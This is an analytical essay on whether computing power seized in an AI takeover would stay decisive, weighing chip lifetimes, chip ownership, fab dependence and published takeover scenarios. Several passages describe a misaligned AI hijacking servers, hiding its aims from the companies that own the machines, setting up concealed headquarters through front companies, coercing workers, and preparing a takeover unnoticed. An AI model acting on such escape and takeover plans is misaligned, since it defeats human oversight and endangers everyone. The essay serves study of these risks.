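# Would Seized AI Computing Power Stay Decisive? Chip Lifetimes and Dependence on Chip Factories

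## What would be seized, and how it loses value

Advanced AI systems run on specialised computer chips, almost all of which are made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research institute Epoch AI. In some scenarios of AI catastrophe, a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend), or a group of people with an AI's help, seizes a large share of the world's computing power and uses it against everyone else. Chips fail and newer ones outperform them, so the seized computing power would lose value if its holder could not replace the chips. People who take such scenarios seriously disagree about how fast this would happen and whether the holder would also need the chip factories.

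Suppose that at the end of 2025 someone gains control of half the world's AI chips but can't make more. Chip designers had by then sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the holder has about 10 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The world total had tripled during 2025. If it tripled again in 2026 and every new chip went to somebody else, the holder's share would fall from half to a sixth, even if none of its chips failed. The holder would still have 10 million H100-equivalents, more than five times what OpenAI was using at the start of 2026. Whether that is a strong position depends on what the holder wants to do with the chips and whether the rest of the world is still able to buy more.

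### Accelerators and what they need

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. *AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines such chips as fast and efficient at the calculations AI needs but slow and inefficient at others. Examples include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

An accelerator needs a server with ordinary processors, memory and power supplies, and a fast network that joins it to thousands of others so that they can work on one model. It also needs cooling equipment, and technicians to replace the boards, cables and pumps that break. According to figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 in its server needs up to about 1,275 watts, or about 1,450 with its share of the building's other computing equipment, excluding cooling. Epoch estimates that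 OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.74 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts. At that ratio, 10 million H100-equivalents would need about 11 gigawatts, roughly the output of eleven large nuclear reactors. A takeover that brought down the electricity grid could put the whole stock out of use long before the chips wore out.

To add up different chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The documentation for Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the world totals, calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on chips' specifications on paper. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents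 therefore probably overstates how much an old stock of chips is worth for running agents.

### Stock, flow and compute share

The stock is all the AI computing power installed at a given moment, and the flow is the new computing power that factories produce in a given period. A party's compute share is its own stock divided by the world's, so it can fall even if the party's stock doesn't change.

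Epoch's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents counts chips sold, and a chip may wait weeks or months between sale and first use. About 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if the wait is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. Seized chips that had not been installed would provide no computing power until they were. Cumulative sales rose from about 16 million to about 20 million in the last three months of the year, which gives an idea of the flow of new chips.

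Epoch AI estimates that those quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extrapolating from 4 million at that rate would put cumulative sales near 40 million by the end of September 2026, though Epoch allows that growth may have slowed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the build-out because new manufacturing capacity takes years to add.

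Epoch's sales count doesn't subtract chips that have failed or gone out of service. This is reasonable for the world as a whole, because sales have grown so quickly that the last two years' shipments would make up most of the total even if chips lasted forever. But it doesn't work for a seized stock that receives no new chips, because failures are then the only thing that changes the count, and their rate can't be worked out from the world total.

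### How a seizure happens affects what survives it

Seizure means taking control of AI chips against the will of those entitled to control them, whether by force, by intrusion or from inside the organisation that runs them. Each route leaves the holder with a different supply chain.

An AI could hijack machines by breaking into the software that manages data centres, or by copying itself onto servers without their owners' consent. The owners would still have the buildings, the staff and the power switches, and TSMC would keep filling orders from the AI's opponents. The AI would hold some of the existing chips but receive no new ones, and it could not count on anyone to replace a failed board. The owners may take the machines back well before they become too old to use.

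An AI that acts through the machines' lawful owners is much better placed than a hijacker. Managers follow its advice on what to buy, and engineers let it run their clusters, without knowing that it is pursuing its own goals. The company still pays its electricity bill, the technicians come to work, and next year's chips arrive under contract. The AI keeps the benefit of the whole supply chain until somebody finds out. It may then be left, like the hijacker, with only the machines it can hold and no further deliveries.

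A human faction that uses AI to take over a state gets the data centres on that state's soil, the companies the state can command, and a workforce that includes electricians and chip engineers. Unlike a hijacking AI, it would therefore have people to do repairs. A faction that took the United States would have most of the world's AI chips but would still depend on factories in Taiwan for most new ones. Whether Taiwan kept selling to the faction would depend on politics and force.

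### What it means to lose value, and to be decisive

"Depreciation" means three different things in this debate. Physical failure is the permanent breakdown of a chip. Obsolescence is a working chip's loss of value when newer chips do more for the same money or electricity. An accounting schedule is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's cost in its books, though the chip may fail sooner or work for much longer.

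A commercial owner may scrap a working accelerator because a newer one would make better use of the same power supply, but someone who seized chips and couldn't get newer ones would run them until they broke. So the age at which companies retire chips is probably a poor guide to how long seized chips would be useful. Epoch says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figure is disputed.

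"Decisive" is ambiguous too. A stock of chips can be decisive because it is enough for some task, such as running as many copies of an AI as it would take to design a weapon or to plan and direct a new chip industry. It can also be decisive because it provides more computing power than any rival has. A stock that is enough for a fixed task remains enough until too many chips fail, even if rivals buy better ones. Epoch estimates, for example, that 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. A lead over rivals can disappear even while every seized chip still works, because rivals can add newer chips.

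The two meanings overlap when the task is to defeat somebody. How much computing power is enough to win a conflict depends on how much the other side has, so a stock that would be enough this year might not be enough in two years. But a lead need not last if the holder can use it quickly to disarm its rivals or stop their deliveries of chips. Most of the disagreement about seized computing power comes down to whether the holder could do this before losing the lead.

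### Who has the chips now

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It left out the first quarter of 2026 because that data was not final. Google has the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), so no single company owns the half that the simple case supposes.

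The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. The table's estimates of use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the machines |
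|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

An AI that gained control of all the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would have had 10% to 15% of the AI computing power running worldwide. All five developers together probably used less than half of the world's total. Seizing half the world's chips would therefore be far larger in scale than a loss of control at one laboratory. If an AI seized the machines used by OpenAI or Anthropic, other companies could still shut down the buildings that house them.

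Computing power may not stay this dispersed. In an illustration by Epoch, the top two developers start with a fifth of the world's computing power, and their computing power grows a third faster each year than the world's total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

By country the stock is more concentrated. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Chinese companies owned only a little over 5% at the end of 2025, but that figure omits smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the country's total and would account for much of the gap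 between the two Chinese shares. A machine's location largely determines which country's police and army can physically reach it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that location does not determine who uses the machine, since customers can access many of these systems remotely through cloud services.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. By December, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a wide interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the five largest together have about 4.9 million, by Epoch AI's figures. On the central estimate, seizing all 86 of September's sites by force would have captured less than half of the world's running AI chips. Of the three routes, only taking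 over the American state would bring so large a share under one authority at once. An AI working by intrusion or through owners would have to succeed at several of the big cloud companies.

There are three views on what would follow a seizure of AI chips. The first is that the chips already built would last long enough for the holder to win outright or build its own chip industry. The second is that a takeover without the supply chain would fail, because the holder's machines would break down with nobody left to replace them. The third is that an AI able to seize so much would know it still needed the supply chain and its workers, and so would keep them going.

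## The view that the chips already built are enough

People who argue that the existing chips would last long enough are usually answering the objection that a misaligned AI can't simply kill everyone, because the power stations and data centres would soon stop, and the AI with them. Those who raise this objection say that an AI that wanted to survive would first have to build up a workforce of perhaps hundreds of thousands of robots, which would give humans time to notice. Defenders of the view reply that this badly underestimates how much humans would leave behind.

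### What humans would leave behind

An AI that outlived the human race would inherit every chip, power station and warehouse on Earth. Solar panels would keep producing electricity for years without attention, and those who hold this view expect nuclear and hydroelectric stations to run unattended for weeks or months. That seems doubtful for nuclear stations, since reactors generally shut down automatically when they lose their connection to the grid. But an AI with time to prepare could store energy or set up a data centre with its own power station. It would need only one working site to start from, so it could survive power failures across most of the world.

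On this view, the chips have a working half-life of several decades and last longest when idle. If the holder has 10 million H100-equivalents with a half-life of 20 years, five million would still work after 20 years and about 300,000 after a century. If the half-life were only five years, about 600,000 would still work after 20 years, but only about ten after a century. So the holder could be quite wrong about the half-life and still have a large stock for a couple of decades. For the stock to last a century, the holder would need the optimistic 20-year half-life or a large reserve of idle chips.

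An AI would have a reserve of spare chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 chip designers had sold 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents that were not yet running. An AI could keep these packaged as spares. Retired machines that still worked would add to the reserve. The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of the Titan supercomputer, which could have kept running when its owners replaced it with a newer one. But most of the world's billions of chips are in phones and ordinary computers, and few of those could run a large AI model.

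A century might be plenty of time for an AI to rebuild chip production. Humans built the first transistor in 1947 and reached today's accelerators in less than 80 years. The AI would also have the textbooks, the abandoned factories and millions of finished chips to study.

Some supporters of this view think the AI would need to rely on existing infrastructure for only months. An AI able to defeat humanity would probably also be improving its own software very quickly. If the software's efficiency doubled five times, a thirty-second of the chips could do the work that all of them did before. A few doublings might be enough for the AI to design robots that could build everything else it needed, and the old infrastructure would only have to last until then. One objection is that the AI would need enough robots to run the chip factories and all their suppliers, including the makers of ultrapure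 water and silicon. Supporters reply that it would need few new chips until its technology was advanced enough to make them easily.

This reply is persuasive about failed chips, since better software can make up for losing them, but less so about everything else. Better software doesn't replace a broken pump or assemble a robot, and new machines usually fail several times before they work. How quickly the AI could get them working depends on how far careful thought and simulation can replace physical trials. Nobody has much evidence about that for an AI far more capable than today's.

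### Starting from one chip

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has described roughly the smallest starting point that might be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he imagines an otherwise empty Earth with one AI server, one solar cell and one robot body that the AI operates remotely. The robot builds a crude second robot out of salvaged car parts. The two robots find more parts and build two more, and those four bring the total to eight.

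In a fuller version of the story, the AI is as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann and starts with two robots, so that one can repair the other. The robots search the empty houses for graphics cards and solar panels, and each card paired with a panel runs another copy of the AI. The copies keep their chips cool and free of dust because they can't yet replace them. Eventually there are enough robots and copies to start making chips, perhaps by simpler methods than the industry uses today. This might take a very long time, but the AI can wait because it has no competitors.

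In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI integrated with factories, mines, chip fabs and the robots to operate them, so that its population can keep growing with no human labour. Byrnes's AI would start with none of that and rely on what humans left behind. If his story is right, an AI could safely get rid of humans before it was self-sufficient, provided it became so before the last chips failed.

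The story works only if a human-level AI can run on one chip or a few, the robots can build and repair other robots, no humans are left to interfere, and the chips last until the AI can make new ones.

### How many chips one AI needs

Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI of von Neumann's ability at human speed. He assumed that somebody had already spent a few years making the program more efficient.

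Byrnes starts his estimate from the human brain, in which he thinks between 10^13 and 10^14 signals cross the connections between neurons each second. He allows one arithmetic operation for each signal, which gives at most 10^14 operations a second. He then argues that a program written for silicon would need far fewer, perhaps a hundredth as many, because it could use the brain's methods without simulating its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which is vastly faster than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Byrnes also estimates that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory.

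Today's leading AI systems need more than one chip. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, more than four H100s can hold. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 H100s or 42 RTX 4090s just to hold it, and more to run it. Byrnes's estimate is for a different kind of AI, since he is confident that an AI of von Neumann's ability would need important new ideas. His one-chip premise may therefore be right about some future kind of AI but wrong about one developed from today's language models.

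A single chip can sometimes handle a model too big for its own memory by fetching the model in pieces from the computer's main memory. The essayist Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory* lists *MegaTrain*, a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues on training language models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU. Fetching a model in pieces usually makes it much slower. An AI with decades to spare might accept slow planning, but it would struggle to control a robot's hands in real time.

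The alternative is to split the model across several chips, which then have to exchange results constantly. Inside a server, an H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, while a fast home internet connection carries about an eighth of a gigabyte a second. Robots could carry RTX 4090s into one building and wire them together, but the cards have no dedicated link to each other, so they would still communicate far more slowly than chips in a purpose-built server. An AI that needed a large model would do better to keep an existing data centre running than to collect graphics cards from homes.

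Scattered chips are still useful for work that divides into independent pieces. Gwern points out in *hardware hedging* that a search through many possible lines of play or reasoning often divides this way, and that volunteers' computers across the internet have done such work for the Go program Leela Zero. For instance, a surviving AI could test designs on scavenged cards while its main model ran in the data centre.

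Estimates of the computing power that a human-level AI needs differ enormously. The table shows how many copies of such an AI could run on 10 million H100-equivalents. It assumes a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second for each H100 and ignores limits on memory and communication, so the real numbers would be lower. The second row comes from a report by Cotra that compared AI systems with the brain. The third is the median of 108 forecasts on the website Metaculus, which Byrnes considers at least three thousand times too high. The last is his own example of a requirement under which his scenario would fail.

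| Estimate | Needed for one human-level AI | Copies on 10 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper figure, 10^14 operations a second | One-twentieth of an H100 | 200 million |
| Cotra's central estimate, 10^15 | Half an H100 | 20 million |
| Metaculus median in early 2023, 3 × 10^17 | 150 H100s | About 67,000 |
| Byrnes's failure case | 10,000 high-end GPUs | About 1,000 |

Even a thousand tireless scientists of von Neumann's ability could probably work out how to restart an industry if their data centres kept running and they had enough robots. But a single AI that needs 10,000 GPUs can't start again from a solar panel and a house full of salvage. Byrnes accepts this, and writes that the story "basically falls apart" if each robot needs 10,000 GPUs.

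The difference is just as large for electricity. A typical 400-watt solar panel in a sunny place averages perhaps 80 watts over a year, including nights. A gaming computer drawing 600 watts would need seven or eight panels and some batteries, which a competent electrician could collect from houses on one street and connect. Ten thousand H100s in their servers would need about 160,000 panels, not counting cooling, and enough batteries to run them overnight.

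The objection that the electricity grid would fail within days or weeks does not apply to an AI that runs on its own solar panels. Someone who thinks takeovers depend on long supply chains can accept that such an AI would rebuild, though slowly and with great difficulty. The objection is still serious for an AI that needs a data centre, unless the AI has secured a dedicated power supply and the means to maintain it.

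### Robots, repairs and survivors

Cheap robots can already do many household jobs, including cooking a meal, when a person controls them, and students have built some of these robots for a few tens of thousands of dollars. Building a working robot out of car parts is much harder. In the story, the robots must also do this repeatedly, because their population grows only if each one builds more than one replacement before it wears out. If each robot built another every month and none broke, one robot would become about a thousand in ten months. If each wore out after building half a replacement, the population would shrink however intelligent the AI was.

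Some things would help an AI get above that threshold. It could take motors, batteries and tools from the shops and factories humans had left, and even a poorly made robot would be good enough if it could carry things or hold a part still. The AI would probably start with more than two robots, since it could wait to act until humans had built thousands. So this premise seems plausible, but nobody has shown a group of robots maintaining itself from salvaged parts.

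The premise that no humans are left is much more demanding. Byrnes's story starts on an Earth without people, which makes it easier to see whether the machines could recover but leaves out the fight that got rid of the humans. A few thousand survivors who understood what was happening could smash solar panels, cut cables or burn down the building where the AI kept its chips. An AI with one server and one robot could not survive much of this. Spreading across hundreds of sites would let it survive the loss of many, but it would then need more robots, some for defence, and would lose the advantage of starting small.

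The premise that there is plenty of time also assumes that the AI has no opponent. Without one, the AI could take 5 years or 50 to produce its first chip, as long as enough old ones still work. But if people survive and keep some of their industry, each year of delay gives them more time to rebuild.

### Winning by numbers while rivals still have chips

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity even if each were no more capable than a skilled person working remotely from a computer, because there could be so many of them. His scenario begins with humans still present and still owning the servers.

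Karnofsky's calculation uses the framework of Cotra's report. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. He puts this at more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and research how to run more copies on each chip.

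To do 10^30 operations in a year, a developer would need about 16 million H100-equivalents running nonstop at peak speed. That is roughly everything running in the world at the end of 2025, on the higher of the two estimates from Epoch's figures. Karnofsky was imagining an AI developed around 2036, so he could reasonably assume that one developer would have that much. In the nearer future, a population of that size would require both seizing most of the world's stock and achieving the low running cost in the table's first row.

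There might not be useful work for so many copies. *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that hundreds of millions of new workers arriving in about a year would be useful outside the sectors that can absorb large numbers of knowledge workers. It adds that commercial research might matter less in a conflict than, say, fleets of attack drones. The reply still considers an AI takeover plausible, and doesn't think Karnofsky's conclusion depends on such large numbers. This seems right. A million good engineers, hackers and negotiators who all wanted the same thing would be a serious threat, but would still need factories or human allies to make anything.

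The AIs would also need servers that nobody could switch off. Karnofsky concedes that if the AIs' intentions became obvious, humans could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are, which would drastically reduce the AIs' numbers. He therefore expects the AIs to establish a safe headquarters first. They might use persuasion, payment or threats to get people to rent servers and buy property for them. Or they might stay on a company's machines and pretend to be doing the company's work. Once the AIs had weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack them, just as governments hesitate to attack many small countries.

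Karnofsky thinks that a fairly modest property could house a huge population of AIs. At 10^14 operations a second for each copy, a million copies would need at least 50,000 H100s and about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is a large site but ordinary for the industry, and a front company could plausibly run it. At the Metaculus figure, a million copies would need 150 million H100s, several times the world's stock. Whether the AIs could hide in large numbers therefore depends on how much computing power each one needs, as does Byrnes's story.

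In Karnofsky's scenario, the economy keeps working while the AIs gather strength, so they can buy new chips through their allies and don't have to rely on old ones for decades. Their initial stock only has to be enough to start this growth and protect it, which is much easier than supporting a civilisation of machines. But they depend on the chip supply until they have won or can make chips themselves, and they may lose access to it if they are discovered.

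They would also face other people's AIs. Karnofsky assumes that AIs around the world would coordinate against humans, including many of those that humans were relying on for help. If the AIs did coordinate, humans could shut down the ones they caught but would have trouble getting useful work out of the rest, and a seized headquarters would face little organised opposition. If they didn't, the other side could run as many copies per chip. After a year in which the world total tripled, a holder's share would have fallen from half to a sixth, and the other side could run five copies for each of the holder's, assuming equally good software.

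In that case, it would matter little whether the holder's chips lasted 5 years or 30, because the holder might have only a year or two to use its early strength.

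## The view that a takeover without the supply chain defeats itself

Other people think seized chips would lose their value over time. Their argument is clearest for an AI that kills the people it relies on for repairs and new chips.

### Killing everyone as a form of suicide

The research group AI Impacts published the fullest version of this argument on its blog, in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.) The essay answers Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who had written that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. In that case, the essay replies, the AI would probably lose as well:

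1. An AI needs working chips and electricity. People run the power stations, and people make and replace the parts that break.
2. A GPU lasts about five to seven years.
3. New GPUs come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each stage has only a few important firms, the stages are in different parts of the world, and much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.
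4. An AI that killed everyone would have to do all this work itself, and it couldn't be confident of succeeding until it had tried.
5. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it would not bet its survival on skills it had never tested.

If GPUs last only five to seven years, nearly all the chips running at the end of 2025 would be dead by the end of 2032. The argument doesn't need that exact figure, only that the chips fail before the AI learns to make more. In Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. An AI might learn faster than people do, but if it took even ten years, chips that last five to seven years would fail too soon, while most chips with a half-life of several decades would still be working.

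One of the four objections the essay considers is that the AI could work out how to do everything itself. The essay accepts that it might, but says the AI could find out only by trying. Robots with good hands would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still find some skills hard to learn.

The essay argues that if the AI practised running the supply chain before a takeover, people would notice. It is hard to tell whether a very intelligent AI is lying about its aims, but much easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electricity grid.

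The AI might also enslave the necessary workers, or persuade them to help, until it had learned their skills. But according to the essay, it would need the cooperation of all of them, in many countries, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few. This reply is weaker if the AI needs fewer workers. Ajeya Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems going. If automation reduced that to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

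The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survived. The essay answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power or kill anyone. That is true of a calculating AI, but a foolish one could still do both. A reader who commented on the essay imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 program that somebody had instructed to destroy humanity. The successor plays at being an evil AI and hacks into much of the world's computing and power. Later it needs maintenance, and nobody is left to do it. Such an AI would die, as the essay predicts, but only after causing a catastrophe.

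In a comment that AI Impacts published under the essay, another reader complained that it makes "no effort whatsoever" to think from the AI's perspective and so misses obvious ways of reducing the difficulties. The reader suggests asking what the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could do to help an AI keep running without people. For example, such a person could order several years' supply of spare boards or pay for a data centre with its own solar farm, and neither would look strange in the accounts. These purchases would give the AI more time to build a chip factory.

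Others pointed out that an AI able to kill everyone in a second would surely have made itself independent of people first. AI Impacts could accept this, because its conclusion only covers an AI that kills people before making sure it can manage without them. So a lot depends on whether an AI could make sure of its independence without alarming anyone.

### Whether anyone would notice the preparations

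It is hard to see how an AI could practise advanced chipmaking in secret. A leading-edge factory costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build, according to *The Silicon Leash*, an essay about AI's dependence on the chip industry. It also needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. *One does not simply replace the humans*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about robots. An AI could pretend to be friendly and get people to build some robots, but mass production requires everything from silicon mines to assembly lines, all of which takes time.

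However, people would also have to find the preparations alarming, and chip companies are already openly automating their factories because they expect it to be profitable.

Hardly any people work in the most modern cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where machines process silicon wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. STMicroelectronics plans to put more than 100 humanoid robots into its older factories to carry wafers and load machines. Even modern factories still need workers to unpack products and move materials between floors. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, the main makers of memory chips, want mobile robots to take over such jobs and are working on a shared charging standard for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*.

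Robots are also starting to do inspections. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that two four-legged robots at GlobalFoundries' plants in Singapore carried out more than 90,000 inspections between April and November 2026 and completed 99% of their missions. GlobalFoundries will begin testing a humanoid robot in early 2027. It doesn't make the most advanced chips, but it is learning which factory jobs a robot can do.

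Repairs are harder to automate. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* reports that Samsung created a team for factory robots in September 2026 and that maintenance will probably be its first target. The work is at an early stage. Procedures differ from machine to machine, so Samsung has to standardise them before a robot can follow them. It will presumably write down some of its engineers' unwritten knowledge in the process, which AI Impacts expects an AI to lack. Samsung says its factories will be autonomous by 2030.

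An AI developer may soon have its own chip factory. Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla are building Terafab, a Texas plant meant to produce processors and memory and package them in one place. Musk hopes for volume production in late 2028, a date he calls highly aspirational, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). Terafab will still depend on ASML and on toolmakers in the United States and Japan.

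An AI with hidden aims could learn a lot about chipmaking at one of these companies by doing the job its owners gave it. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) predicts that this will happen throughout the economy. (MIRI is a research institute that campaigns for a halt to the development of ever more powerful AI.) In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good AIs, but the firm that follows its AI blindly trades far more often and makes much more money than the one that checks every recommendation. Once people depend on an AI, they find it hard to give up. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and saved 100 without it, removing the AI looks like killing 100 people a week.

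But companies may not automate as fully as an AI would need. Lee expects them to automate 95% to 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest. He also doubts that saving on wages alone would make a fully automatic chip factory very profitable. Cotra replies that AI companies will want far more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helps the industry build factories faster will be worth a lot of money. Chip output now grows about 7% a year. But a Samsung engineer estimates in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that it would grow only 8.4% to 9.1% a year even if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and humanoid robots arrived tomorrow. If this estimate is right, companies have less incentive to replace the last workers than Cotra thinks.

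No company has an obvious reason to run the entire supply chain, from the quartz mine to the finished server, without people. A full rehearsal would therefore be visible and strange, and to that extent AI Impacts is right. But an AI could practise most of the parts separately, with everyone's approval, and decide how much risk to accept on the parts it hadn't practised. The best warning sign would probably be a fall in the number of people the chain needs, a number Cotra would like somebody to measure.

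### The silicon leash

*The Silicon Leash* goes further than AI Impacts by arguing that people will need the AI as much as it needs them. It claims that a superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years, because it would need ASML's machines, ASML's more than 5,000 suppliers, and know-how that workers would not share with an AI that had taken over by force. The essay also says that AI would put so many office workers out of a job that people would stop buying things and the chip factories would lose their customers. The AI would then get no new chips, and people would have no income. The essay proposes that the two sides agree in advance that the AI will help run the economy for the benefit of both.

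The essay doesn't explain its estimate of 10 to 20 years. It mentions that ASML spent 17 years developing its EUV machines, which print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. But inventing such a machine is harder than copying one that already works. The estimate therefore seems too long for an AI that has the machines and the cooperation of the people who build them, though it could easily be too short for an AI that has neither.

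The economic argument is weaker. The essay divides spending on chips among companies, governments and consumers, and claims that chip factories start to close if the total falls below about $300 billion a year. In its scenario, unemployment passes 30% in the early 2030s, companies cut their spending by 40%, and governments cut theirs by half. A basic income of $15,000 a year for 250 million adults costs $3.75 trillion, of which only 1%, or about $37 billion, reaches chipmakers. The essay's total for 2035 is $334 billion, barely above the threshold.

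| Source of spending | 2024 | Essay's figure for 2035 | 2024 figures after the essay's cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | $350–400 billion | $150 billion | $210–240 billion |
| Governments | $150–180 billion | $75 billion | $75–90 billion |
| Consumers | $100–120 billion | $109 billion | $109 billion |
| Total | $600–700 billion | $334 billion | $394–439 billion |

The essay's figures are inconsistent. A 40% cut would take about $150 billion from company spending and leave well over $200 billion, but the essay's final sum uses $150 billion as the amount left. With the cuts the essay describes, the total stays about $100 billion above the threshold. The essay also doesn't derive the threshold, and it calls the automation rates behind the scenario illustrative.

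The essay also seems to be wrong about who pays for chip factories, because AI is currently the main reason for building them. An article in Fortune (2025) argues that the promise of AI justifies today's high chip prices, and that advanced chipmaking would become unsustainable if that promise faded and nothing replaced it. In 2026, Samsung and SK hynix committed $585 billion to new factories in South Korea, according to a Reuters figure that SoylentNews repeats. At the time, AI companies' demand for memory was causing shortages and making consumer electronics more expensive.

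*The Silicon Leash* considers the possibility that rich AI companies might pay for the whole supply chain, but argues that many suppliers also need other customers. A company that makes photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print chip patterns, also serves the car and medical industries and might close the product line if those markets collapsed. A replacement supplier would need two or three years to qualify. Some suppliers could close product lines this way, but chipmakers that badly needed a chemical would pay more for it. The industry has also coped with a sudden loss of supply before. Ukraine supplied roughly half the world's chip-grade neon until its two main producers stopped work in March 2022, but the essay notes that stockpiles and recycling prevented a shortage.

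Even if both sides depended on each other, the AI could do without people after 10 or 20 years. It would then need some other reason to keep its side of the agreement.

### Losing to whoever keeps the factories

A takeover could also defeat itself without anyone dying. If the AI's opponents kept control of TSMC and its suppliers, the AI's share of computing power would shrink with every delivery of new chips. The opponents could use those chips to find copies of the AI, protect their networks and plan how to retake the seized machines.

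This view is an inference from how fast the world's stock of chips is growing. The closest published argument is in *One does not simply replace the humans*, which argues that if an AI needed years to prepare, other advanced AIs would have time to appear, and some of them would defend people. The essay treats an AI that wants to save humans as being as likely as one that wants to kill them. A commenter gives a good reason to doubt this: many different goals could lead an AI to kill people merely because they were in its way. If AIs coordinated against humans, as Karnofsky expects, new chips would also do little to help the takeover's opponents.

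The opponents would also need to protect a handful of factories, which the AI might be able to destroy even if it couldn't capture them. They would need machines and spare parts for those factories too, and three of the companies supplying Terafab, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are American. A human faction that used AI to take over the United States could refuse to sell these companies' machines and parts to anyone else. An AI that had only hijacked some servers couldn't do that, so it would be in much greater danger of being overtaken than the faction would.

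### Taking control without killing anyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, led a study of whether AI could kill every human. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things the AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that could do it, people to help and conceal it, and the ability to keep running without human support. Dependence on the chip supply chain is a serious obstacle to the last requirement. But an AI could still rule people while depending on them.

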